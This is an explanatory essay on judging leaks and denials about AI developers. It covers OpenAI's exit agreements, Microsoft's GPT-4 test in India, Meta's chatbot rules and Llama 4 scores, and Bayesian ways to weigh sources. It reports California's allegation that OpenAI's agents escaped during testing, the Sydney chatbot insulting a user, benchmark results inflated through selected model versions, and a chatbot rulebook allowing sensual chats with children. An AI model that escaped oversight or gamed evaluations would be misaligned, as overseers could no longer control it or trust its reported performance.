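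Officials were still deciding how to implement California's law in November 2026, according to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026). New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws for frontier developers, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

States can also use older laws that were not written for AI. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that they had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal warnings (Fortune, 2026). Its claims include deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, and it seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). California's complaint, which cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs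 that its agents had escaped.

Both cases are unproven, and an attorney general's complaint is a one-sided document too. According to Wells's summary in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (2026), OpenAI replied to California that it had improved safety since the summer. That could be true without contradicting anything California alleges about July. OpenAI will have to answer the allegations more specifically in court.

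Securities law now matters more for Anthropic, whose shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It already applied to listed companies such as Google's parent, Alphabet. Rule 10b-5 forbids false statements of important facts in connection with buying or selling shares. It covers private share sales as well, but a listed company has far more investors who could sue, and they can use its share price to measure their losses.

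The rule also covers half-truths, statements that mislead by omission. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that this part of the rule does not punish pure silence. If Anthropic told investors that a model had passed its hacking tests but left out that the model had escaped during one of them, the company could be liable. It would usually not be liable under this rule if it had never mentioned the tests, though another law might require it to disclose them. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to say less, but it also makes the specific claims they do make somewhat more believable.

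Investors who sue over vague optimism usually lose, because courts assume that nobody relies on a phrase such as "industry-leading safety". Lawyers put warnings such as "our models may behave in ways we cannot control" in share documents to protect the company from later lawsuits. Even a careful company would include that sentence, so it is less of an admission against interest than it looks. A statement that a particular model had already behaved this way, with the date, would be far more informative.

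## Which accounts held up once more evidence came out?

Outsiders can seldom check a disputed account of an AI developer, but sometimes a company changes its answer, a witness testifies or more documents come out. The new evidence usually supports one part of the account and leaves another unresolved, so it helps to split each account into separate claims.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. That stake could be worth millions of dollars.

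Sam Altman replied the next day in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes in full. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Because this admission went against his own interest, it settled the main point of Vox's report.

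On 22 May, Vox published some of the documents. A termination letter signed by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. The incorporation papers of the company that handled the equity, dated 10 April 2023, gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' stakes or stop them from selling. Altman's signature appeared on those papers three times.

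The signatures prove that Altman approved the papers and could have learned about the clauses by reading them, so he is responsible for the clauses. They don't prove that he read the papers, remembered the clauses 13 months later, or knew staff were using them to press people into silence. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* overstated the evidence when it said the documents "suggest Altman did know". Vox had written, more cautiously, that they complicated his claim.

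Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare for them. Suppose Altman would have signed these papers 95% of the time if he knew about the clauses and 70% of the time if he didn't. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.4, which would raise a reader's estimate of the probability that he knew from 50% to 58%. The three signatures count as one piece of evidence because he presumably signed the papers together. The ratio should be somewhat higher if the clauses were odd enough for someone to have mentioned them to him, and an employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

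Kwon's signature is stronger evidence about him, because the letter he signed stated the threat plainly. In a message to staff that also leaked, he wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier.

Altman's claim that OpenAI never took back any equity has held up, but it did not address whether former employees could sell theirs. After one departing employee consulted a lawyer and declined to sign, the company warned him that he could not take part in future share sales. Because OpenAI was a private company, its employees depended on those sales to turn their equity into money. OpenAI could have excluded someone from every sale and still truthfully said that it had taken nothing back.

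In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the threat under his own name. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he said the paperwork and his exchanges with the company had made it clear that he would lose his equity if he refused to sign. He refused anyway. His willingness to give up the money is good evidence that he sincerely wanted to speak freely. By the time he made this statement, OpenAI had apologised, dropped the clause and begun releasing former employees from their promises.

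No later evidence has settled what Altman knew. In a court declaration of April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused him of having "directly lied to employees" about it, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor. The court never tested his claim, because the judge refused to accept the brief that he and other former employees had filed, finding that it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions. When Altman testified in May 2026, he defended his honesty in general terms (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*), which is weak evidence about a particular clause.

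### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Kokotajlo also told the New York Times in June 2024 that in 2022 Microsoft had tested in India a version of Bing that some OpenAI staff believed contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did this without approval from the companies' joint safety board. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the Times that the tests had not involved GPT-4, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft later confirmed that the tests had involved GPT-4.

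Accounts differ on when Microsoft changed its answer. Madhyamam places the confirmation after The New Yorker's April 2026 article, which is probably almost two years too late. Shaw appears to have reversed himself in June 2024, soon after the denial, when he acknowledged that small tests on Bing had included results from an early version of GPT-4. The allegation had also been published before The New Yorker's article, in a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article about Altman, according to *Anonymous Sources*, a review by the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

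Madhyamam is also unreliable on what The New Yorker reported. It says the magazine reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing, but Farrow and Marantz wrote that Microsoft had released "an early version of ChatGPT" in India without a required safety review. They added that Altman had neglected to mention this in hours of briefings to OpenAI's board. Madhyamam repeats that he did not mention it, but also says that nobody had told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, in which case Altman may have had nothing to report.

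On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's public support forum about a chatbot called Sydney, which had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not authenticate the exchange, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. The complaint supports the claim that Microsoft was testing a badly behaved chatbot in India that autumn, but it does not show which model the chatbot used.

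Microsoft's earlier statements could easily have misled someone trying to check the story, even if they were all true. In February 2023 the company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, which leaves open what it was testing there two years later. In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had used their joint review process on several models, including GPT-4, and described these reviews as happening before a model's first release. A reader would naturally have concluded that the board reviewed GPT-4 before any member of the public used it.

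Shaw's denial was specific, and it came from the company that had run the tests. Kokotajlo worked for a different company and was repeating what others had told him, yet he was right. Shaw may have made an honest mistake, because a spokesman has to rely on whichever engineers he asks. Something similar had happened in February 2023, when a tweet quoted by Semafor claimed that Sydney had received "literally zero negative feedback of this type" in its first year. Its author later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

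### Meta's rules for chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It was about 200 pages long, and Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had approved it, according to AIWI. It allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, and to give false medical information if they added a disclaimer.

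Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children. A spokesman called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which is hard to reconcile with the list of people who had approved them. But reviewers can approve a 200-page document without studying every example. Their approval makes Meta responsible for the rules, but it doesn't prove that any senior person wanted the passages about children.

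The document also could not show how often the chatbots had held such conversations with children. That would have required a search of the chat logs. AIWI lists the consequences of the story, including a letter from 44 state attorneys general and a Senate investigation. These show how seriously officials took the document, but they are not further evidence about the chatbots' behaviour.

### The Llama 4 benchmarks

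When Meta released its first Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high score for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous chatbots gave the better answer. Users soon noticed that Meta had earned the score with a different version from the one they could download. An anonymous poster who claimed to have worked on the models made the more serious accusation that managers had wanted to put test questions into the training data, so that the model would do well on questions it had been trained on. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, replied that it was "simply not true" that Meta had trained on test sets.

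The complaint that Meta's score came from a different version of the model was correct. Meta had disclosed in its announcement, though not prominently, that an "experimental" chat version achieved the score. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and the ordinary version ranked far lower when the site tested it. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores.

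LeCun was talking about choosing the most flattering version of the model for each test, whereas Al-Dahle had denied training on the test questions. The first is misleading but doesn't require the second, so LeCun's remark doesn't prove that Al-Dahle lied. No solid evidence seems to have come out that Meta trained on the questions, though outsiders would need the training data to rule it out. LeCun was senior enough to hear what had happened, although he ran a separate research group. He also had some reason to criticise his former colleagues, because he was leaving to start his own company after a reorganisation that had put other people in charge of Meta's AI work.

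AIWI combines the benchmark story with a report that Llama 4 Behemoth, a larger model, was "not ready", and attributes both to anonymous Meta engineers. Evidence that Behemoth was delayed does little to support the story about Maverick's score, and vice versa.

### The exposed drafts about Claude Mythos

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed drafts about its unreleased model Claude Mythos. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 3,000 unpublished files from the company's website were open to anyone who knew how to request them. Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at Cambridge, reviewed the files for the story. In the drafts, Anthropic called the new model the most capable it had trained. The company then closed access to the files and confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers, describing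 it as a "step change" with much better performance in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity.

Anthropic published Claude Mythos Preview the following month, which confirmed the drafts' claim that a new model was coming. The UK AI Security Institute's separate evaluation is a better check on how capable the model was than Anthropic's own technical report and risk assessment. Anthropic had written the drafts as possible publicity, so agreement between them and its later announcements would mostly show that the company had kept to the same message.

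An Anthropic spokesperson played down the exposure, saying the files did not involve core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. That list leaves out employees, and one exposed image had a title referring to an employee's parental leave.

The Decoder's shorter article, *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*, also made the leak sound more revealing than Nolan's report had. It described nearly 3,000 "internal documents", while Nolan had written that many of the files appeared to be unused images, banners and logos.

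### The safety approval for GPT-4 Turbo

According to AIWI, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Altman had told OpenAI's board that the legal department had approved GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, and that a lawyer denied this. Farrow and Marantz later gave a slightly different account of what seems to be the same episode. They wrote that Altman told Mira Murati the model did not need safety approval, and cited Kwon, then the company's general counsel. When Murati asked Kwon over Slack, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

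Murati said under oath in May 2026 that Altman had falsely told her that lawyers had cleared the company to skip a safety step, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. As with the rest of Sutskever's memos, her testimony strengthens the earlier reports but is not a second source for them.

Kwon's message is the best evidence, because he wrote it at the time and had no obvious reason to make Altman look bad. An OpenAI representative did not dispute it and told The New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal". Altman therefore very likely misdescribed the legal advice, though the message does not show whether he did so deliberately or misunderstood something Kwon had said. It is also unclear whether Altman repeated the claim to the board or whether someone confused the board with Murati when summarising the story.

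### Leaks that fared worse

On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board before the firing about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Two anonymous sources said the letter was one of several reasons for the dismissal. The report connected the letter with a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter. OpenAI declined to comment, but a source told The Verge that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough.

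The project was real. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak" a week later, and the same line of work reportedly led to o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024. But no copy of the letter seems to have become public, even though memos, private messages and depositions from people involved in the dismissal have come out in Musk's lawsuit.

The directors who fired Altman have given a different reason. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that Helen Toner, a former director, said in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT and had given it misleading information. Two years later, according to *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026), jurors in Musk's case watched a former director testify that the board fired Altman because his lies fostered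 a "toxic culture of lying". According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale's review also ruled out concern about the pace of development as the cause.

None of these people appears to have blamed a letter about Q*. Suppose a reader thought there was a 50% chance that the letter had played an important part, and a 70% chance that at least one of them would have mentioned it if it had. If none of them did, the first probability falls to about 23% (0.3/1.3). The directors may have stayed quiet at first to protect a trade secret, but they had less reason to once OpenAI was selling the technology. The story probably spread so widely because the board had barely explained its decision and a dangerous discovery was an exciting explanation.

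Leaked release dates have also been wrong. In May 2024 Reuters reported, citing two sources, that OpenAI planned to announce a search product the following Monday. Altman wrote that the announcement would be "not gpt-5, not a search engine", and that Monday OpenAI presented GPT-4o. It announced a prototype search product in July. In October 2024 The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to release a model code-named Orion by December. Altman called this "fake news", and a spokesperson said the company had no plans to release Orion that year. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

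In both cases the product existed but the reported date was wrong. Altman's "fake news" response was therefore too broad, while the spokesperson's narrower denial was accurate. Because the stories were forecasts, the sources may also have described a real plan that OpenAI later changed, perhaps because of the leak.

The claims about Altman's private life, for which Farrow found no evidence, fared worst of all.

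### Why nobody can calculate an accuracy rate

The share of past leaks that proved right may not be a reliable prior probability for the next one. AIWI's review, an apparent starting point for such a count, covers 30 selected anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026. Of the 16 that concern AI safety, seven are about OpenAI, six about Elon Musk's company xAI, two about Meta and one about Anthropic. The number of insiders behind a story ranges from one to more than 30.

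AIWI records what each story led to, but does not judge whether it was true. Across the 16 cases, it mentions one story that the company concerned, Meta, confirmed, and one, about shorter testing times, that an outside organisation, METR, corroborated. It also mentions that the US Environmental Protection Agency denied a report that officials were using xAI's chatbot Grok to find employees critical of Donald Trump. Most of the other outcomes are investigations, political demands and bad publicity. For example, French police raided xAI's offices days after a Washington Post story about the company. The raid suggests that the police had suspicions of their own, but not that every statement in the article was correct.

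AIWI also has a reason to choose cases in which speaking up had an effect, since it exists to support people who speak up. The exit agreements, the Indian test and Meta's chatbot rules are well known largely because speaking up had an effect there too. A leak that had no effect is less likely to appear in a review or to attract the reporting that would show whether it was true.

Even a complete list of leaks would give a misleading rate if true and false ones were not equally likely to be resolved. Suppose insiders make 200 claims and half are true. Evidence later confirms 40 of the true claims but exposes only 5 of the false ones, because a company would have to open its records to disprove them and the sources have no reason to confess. Outsiders then see 45 resolved claims, of which 40 were right:

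apparent accuracy = 40/45 ≈ 89%

true accuracy = 100/200 = 50%

The bias could also run the other way. If companies disproved 30 of the false claims and prevented confirmation of all but 10 of the true ones, the apparent accuracy would be 25%. Nobody knows which scenario is closer to reality.

Some accurate accounts never reach a reporter. AIWI describes a report, from a single anonymous source, that OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and documents to identify leakers. An employee who believed that report might well keep quiet.

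### How the cases compare

| Case | Allegation | Official reply | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Departing staff could lose earned equity unless they signed | Altman admitted the clause but said he had not known | Signed papers, emails, Kokotajlo's statement | Threat confirmed; Altman's knowledge unsettled |
| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft tested it without safety approval | The tests did not use GPT-4 | Microsoft's reversal | Allegation right, denial wrong |
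| Meta's chatbot rules | Rules allowed sensual chats with children | Document genuine, passages erroneous | Meta's confirmation and revision | Rules confirmed; frequency of such chats unknown |
| Llama 4 scores | Meta used a special version | Meta had mentioned an "experimental" version | LMArena's statement, LeCun's remarks | Confirmed |
| Llama 4 training | Meta trained on test questions | Flat denial | None that supports the allegation | Unproven |
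| Claude Mythos drafts | Anthropic had a new, more capable model | Confirmed after the leak | Publication in April 2026 | Confirmed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Altman misdescribed legal advice on safety approval | "Not a big deal" | Kwon's message, Murati's testimony | Very likely true; intent unsettled |
| Q* | A letter about it helped cause Altman's dismissal | No comment | Former directors' accounts | Project real; role in the dismissal unlikely |
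| OpenAI search | Announcement on a given Monday | Altman's denial | GPT-4o announced instead | Date wrong |
| Orion | Release by December 2024 | No plans to release it that year | Release in February 2025 | Date wrong |

The company documents that reporters obtained about the exit agreements, Meta's rules and Claude Mythos all proved genuine. People then argued about what executives had known or whether a passage represented company policy, and the documents weren't enough to settle those disputes. A handful of famous cases can support only a tentative conclusion, but forgery is probably less of a concern with leaked documents from AI developers than how much people infer from them.

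Claims that a company had done something specific also held up better than claims about its plans or motives. The Indian test had already taken place and the special version of Llama 4 already existed, and both left records. The release dates were plans that could still change, and the Q* report was an attempt to explain a group's decision.

The reliability of a denial seems to have depended partly on how much the speaker knew. Altman could say with confidence what OpenAI would announce the following Monday because he helped decide it, but Shaw was answering for tests that other people had run about two years earlier. A reader should therefore ask how a spokesperson knows that an allegation is false, as they would with an anonymous source's claim.

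## How should conflicting accounts be combined into one judgement?

Most disputes about AI developers involve several accounts. Suppose three unnamed insiders tell a newspaper that a developer cut its safety tests short, and the company issues a specific denial. A reader can combine the four accounts into one probability by estimating how much each should count and whether any of them come from the same original source. The figures in this example are hypothetical, but the calculation shows which ones matter most.

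### One insider

Let the prior probability that the developer cut its tests short be 30%. The next step is to decide how much a stranger's word is worth. In their book *Bayesian Epistemology*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2003) proposed a simple model for this. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one says things that have no connection with the truth. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an insider is reliable, and that an unreliable insider would make this accusation half the time, whether or not it was true. The chance of hearing the accusation is then:

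if the developer cut its tests short: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

if it did not: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

likelihood ratio = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

A prior of 30% is odds of 3 to 7, so one insider's word raises the odds to 9 to 7, or 56%.

Real people are neither always right nor as random as a coin toss, but Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, defend the model as a minimal picture for someone who knows almost nothing about a source. The model can also represent bias. If an unreliable insider has a grudge and would make the accusation 90% of the time, the ratio falls from 3 to about 2.1 (0.95/0.45).

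The model leaves out systematic liars. Merdes and colleagues compare it with a model by the philosopher Olsson, in which a source can be wrong more often than right. Someone who thinks an insider is usually wrong would treat the insider's accusation as evidence that the developer had finished its tests. Reading a company's denial this way, as evidence that the accusation is true, is usually a mistake. A company that denies every accusation, true or false, is not reliably wrong, so its denial is not evidence either way.

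### Three insiders and a denial

If the three insiders are independent sources, their ratios multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Suppose also that 80% of developers that had finished their tests would issue this denial, and 40% of those that had not. The denial then has a ratio of one half:

new odds = (3/7) × 27 × (1/2) = 81/14, a probability of about 85%.

Now suppose that all three insiders are repeating what one colleague told them. Together they count as one source:

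new odds = (3/7) × 3 × (1/2) = 9/14, a probability of about 39%.

A newspaper could describe both situations as "three people familiar with the matter", but which one is true affects the probability far more than the company's denial does. Three independent insiders would bring the probability to 92% without a denial, and the denial lowers it by only seven percentage points. The denial would need a ratio of 1/18 to bring it down to 39%, and very few press statements could justify a ratio that extreme.

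Often the sources are only partly independent, or a reader can't tell whether they are independent. The table gives the results for some cases between full independence and complete dependence.

| How the three accounts are related | Combined ratio | Without the denial | With the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27 | 92% | 85% |
| 10% chance that all repeat one person | 11.6 | 83% | 71% |
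| Separate observations, but all three people are reliable or none is | 9 | 79% | 66% |
| 50% chance that all repeat one person | 4.4 | 65% | 49% |
| All repeat one person | 3 | 56% | 39% |

Even a 10% chance that the insiders' accounts share an origin considerably weakens their agreement as evidence. Three independent insiders would all make a false accusation less than 2% of the time, but three insiders repeating one person would do so 25% of the time, because only that person has to be wrong. So if the accusation is false, a shared origin is the most likely explanation for their agreement, even though it seemed improbable at the start.

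The third row describes people who each saw something for themselves but share a weakness. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) gives the example of several doctors who attended the same poor medical course. Three test engineers who used the same misleading checklist to learn when a test is complete would be in a similar position.

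Agreement on an unusual detail can be much stronger evidence than agreement on a general complaint. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) analyses this as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses can make an implausible report more believable than a plausible one. Suppose the insiders say that exactly six of 14 tests were missing. The prior probability of that might be only 2%, but an unreliable source would also rarely invent it, say 5% of the time. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 21 (0.525/0.025).

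| Independent insiders | "The tests were cut short" | "Six of the 14 tests were missing" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2% |
| One | 56% | 30% |
| Two | 79% | 90% |

People who heard the same rumour would also repeat the same detail, so this argument works only after a reporter has ruled out a shared origin. The best way is to ask each insider separately how they know. Two insiders who heard at the same meeting that a test had stopped early could both be mistaken in the same way, but this is very unlikely if one watched the test stop and the other saw an invoice for the unused testing time.

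Opponents can share a reason to exaggerate. A commenter on Zvi's *How To Bounded Distrust* gives the example of a small terrorist group and the government fighting it, both of which want the public to think the group is powerful. Similarly, a developer advertising a new model and a campaigner warning about it may both gain from calling it alarmingly capable. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and someone with no stake in the model's reputation would be a better check.

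### How a report changes trust in its source

An accusation is also evidence about the person making it. A reliable insider would make this one only if it were true, which has a probability of 30%, while an unreliable insider would make it 50% of the time. So the accusation is more likely to come from an unreliable person:

chance that the insider is reliable = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15/0.40 = 37.5%

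The reader now believes the claim more (56% instead of 30%) but trusts the insider less (37.5% instead of 50%). These changes are consistent, and people often reason this way. If a stranger reports seeing a wolf in the park, it is sensible both to look out for a wolf and to wonder whether the stranger is reliable. In this model, trust falls whenever the claim's initial probability is lower than the chance that an unreliable person would make it.

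More independent sources restore that trust. A second insider who agrees brings the first one's reliability back up to 53%, and a third brings it to 61%. To test whether people revise their trust in this way, Madsen and colleagues gave participants an unlikely claim, added sources one at a time, and asked how reliable the sources seemed. Trust fell after the first report and rose as others agreed, as the model predicts. It fell again when participants learned that the sources had all attended the same school, which had a poor reputation. People can evidently allow for dependence between sources when told about it, but news reports seldom mention it.

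The model assumes that a source's reliability doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. Merdes and colleagues consider this reasonable for most claims, but it could fail here. A developer in a hurry may keep its staff badly informed, so insiders could be less reliable when the tests were cut short.

### How two careful readers can drift apart

How much readers trust a source depends on their prior beliefs, so two people can read the same reports and end up further apart. Suppose one reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer cuts its tests short on any given release, and another thinks it is 70%. An insider says the developer cut them short on the latest release, and a spokesperson denies it. Both readers initially give each speaker a 50% chance of being reliable.

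The two statements cancel out, so neither reader changes their mind about the tests. But they do change their minds about the speakers:

| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for each release | 30% | 70% |
| Trust in the insider after the first dispute | 20% | 47% |
| Trust in the spokesperson after the first dispute | 47% | 20% |
| Belief that tests were cut short, after an identical dispute about the next release | 20% | 80% |

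When the same two people contradict each other about the next release, each reader gives more weight to the person they now trust. Two readers who started 40 percentage points apart are now 60 points apart, although both saw the same evidence and neither miscalculated.

This is reasonable if the original disagreement reflected real knowledge. The second reader may have watched the developer break earlier promises, and someone who contradicts a well-founded belief probably does deserve less trust. But it isn't reasonable if the second reader's 70% came from the same insider's earlier stories, because the reader would then be trusting the insider for agreeing with a belief that came from the insider. An admirer of the company who relied on its press releases would make the same mistake.

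The best remedy is to judge sources by whether they were right on claims that someone else has since settled. If an independent inquiry shows that an insider's accusation was true, both readers should raise their trust in that insider from 50% to 67%, however likely they thought the accusation was beforehand. Daniel Kokotajlo earned some trust in this way when Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India, as he had said. Without such checks, readers can judge sources only by how well they agree with what the readers already believe, which may be wrong. Merdes and colleagues simulated Bovens and Hartmann's model and Olsson's model, and concluded that neither solves this problem.

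### What silence is worth

When nobody leaks anything, the silence is evidence that the developer finished its tests, but only to the extent that a leak would have been likely if it hadn't. Suppose that nobody would leak a false story, and that if the tests had been cut short, there is a 60% chance someone would have spoken by now. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and lowers the probability that the tests were cut short from 30% to 15%. If contracts and fear of discovery reduce the chance of a leak to 20%, the ratio is 0.8 and the probability falls only to 26%.

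OpenAI's exit agreements probably discouraged former employees from raising concerns publicly until May 2024, so their silence before then is weak evidence that they had nothing to report.

Companies' searches for leakers weaken the evidence further. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one unnamed source, that OpenAI was using a special version of ChatGPT to find leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives it a news article about the company. It then suggests which files or message channels contained the published information and shows who had access to them.

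It was unclear whether OpenAI had caught anyone this way, but the tool could discourage leaks even if it never identified a leaker. The dismissals described in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (October 2026) could also discourage leaks, regardless of what the three researchers did.

Such a tool should work best when only a few people have seen a document, so silence about closely held decisions is especially weak evidence. It should work less well against someone who describes a conversation from memory, since there may be no file to match. Leakers may therefore hand over fewer documents and give more spoken accounts, which reporters find harder to verify.

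A formula for the chance of a leak comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to show that hoaxes on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon come out. If *N* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, the chance *L* that it has come out after *t* years is

*L* = 1 − *e*^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

The term (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that everyone keeps quiet for a year. Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and unsound forensic work at the FBI. The estimates ranged from about 4 in a million for PRISM to about 245 in a million for the FBI.

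Suppose 200 people at an AI developer knew that it had cut its tests short. At the PRISM rate, the chance of a leak within a year is less than 0.1%, and it would take more than 60 years to reach 5%. At the FBI rate, the chance is nearly 5% after one year. On either estimate, a year without a leak would barely change a reader's mind. But the true rate at an AI developer could be far higher. The Washington Post reported on GPT-4o's one-week tests about two months after the launch, though readers know about that case only because it leaked.

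Critics have attacked Grimes's data for the same reason. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that all three secrets came out and that nobody can count those that never did, which would make the estimates of *p* too high. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted the entire staff of institutions, such as 30,000 people for PRISM, when far fewer could have known. That would make the estimates too low. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, *p* would be about 100 times higher.

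Grimes deliberately chose large head counts, which lowered his estimate of *p*. This was cautious for his argument because it made hoaxes look easier to hide, but it isn't cautious when judging a small team's silence, because a low *p* may understate how informative that silence is.

Grimes's formula for the chance of a leak has problems too. One critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called it a standard probability curve with "completely unsupportable" values. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the equations for groups whose size changes over time and left his conclusions unchanged. Even for a group of constant size, the formula never gives more than a 63% chance of a leak in the first year, no matter how many people know the secret.

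Grimes's model is still a useful reminder to ask how many people knew. Ross argues in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that this kind of reasoning cannot rule out small conspiracies that never need new members. At an AI developer, hundreds of employees might notice that a launch date had moved, but perhaps only five would know that an executive had overruled the safety team. Silence would therefore be much better evidence that the date had not moved than that the safety team had not been overruled. Silence is also weaker evidence if those who knew saw nothing wrong, because an engineer who considered the missing tests unnecessary would have no reason to call a reporter.

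### Rules of thumb instead of numbers

Nobody has measured most of these probabilities, so a reader can choose ones that lead to the conclusion they prefer. A result of 85% then looks more scientific than it is. Experienced reporters and investigators often do without such figures and rely on their sense of what a particular kind of source would and wouldn't do, which may draw on more knowledge than they could put into a formula.

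Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends this approach in *Bounded Distrust* (2022). He argues that even a biased source usually respects certain limits, because crossing them would cause a scandal. A liberal who distrusts Fox News can still believe its live report of a shooting at a baseball stadium, because Fox may slant its coverage but does not stage events with actors. Alexander also describes Soviet citizens who knew how their government exaggerated. When it called a harvest "good" instead of "glorious", they correctly concluded that people would starve.

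This is another reason to trust an AI developer's specific denials more than its general reassurances. A company might call a hurried week of testing "rigorous", but it would probably not falsely claim that a named laboratory had tested a model. Alexander's approach also suggests looking for obvious statements that are missing. For example, OpenAI's WilmerHale summary contains no finding that Altman had been honest with the board.

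Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Bounded Distrust* accepts the central idea but disputes Alexander's claim that "we all know" where the limits are. Mowshowitz thinks the limits have moved and says he is unsure where they are now. This objection is stronger for AI developers than for television news, because California's penalties for false safety statements date only from January 2026 and there is little experience of what happens to a developer that makes one.

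Mowshowitz also describes the "One Time", when the stakes are so high that a source is willing to sacrifice its credibility for a single lie. A developer whose largest product launch depended on one denial might be in that position. Its past record of respecting the limits would then give the reader little help in judging that crucial denial.

Alexander's rule is about lying, so it doesn't protect against honest mistakes. Microsoft's denial that it had tested GPT-4 in India was specific and checkable, so a reader following the rule would have believed it, but it was wrong. Alexander calls his reliance on such judgements "playing with fire", and accepts that someone who lacks the skill may be safer trusting nobody than trusting everybody.

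Rules of thumb also don't remove the need for probabilities. When Mowshowitz considers a report of a shooting from a network that has a motive to exaggerate and shows no live footage, he puts its chance of being true at about 95%. Readers also need a way to combine several statements, which a rule for judging a single statement doesn't provide. The popular rule that three sources are better than one fails badly when all three are repeating the same person.

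### Ranges instead of single figures

A reader who doubts the numbers can replace each one with a range and check which conclusions still hold. The lower column of results uses the end of each range least favourable to the accusation, and the upper column uses the most favourable end.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 20% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio of each insider | 2 | 4 |
| Likelihood ratio of the denial | 0.3 | 0.7 |
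| Result if the insiders are independent | 38% | 97% |
| Result if all three repeat one person | 13% | 65% |

The 85% figure depended on the choice of inputs, so anyone who quoted it alone would be overstating what they knew. But across these ranges, dependence between the insiders' accounts matters more than the denial. Learning that the three accounts share one origin divides the odds by at least 4, while the denial divides them by at most 3.3. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that the next question to ask is whether the accounts share an origin, even if the answer is uncertain.

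Using ranges only partly answers the objection that the numbers are invented, because people have to invent the ranges too. Ranges also don't account for possibilities nobody thought of, such as all three insiders having read the same forged memo. And a range as wide as 38% to 97% may include both probabilities that justify an investigation and some that don't, depending on how harmful a mistake would be. In that case, finding out what each insider's claim is based on is more useful than arguing about whether the prior should be 20% or 40%.

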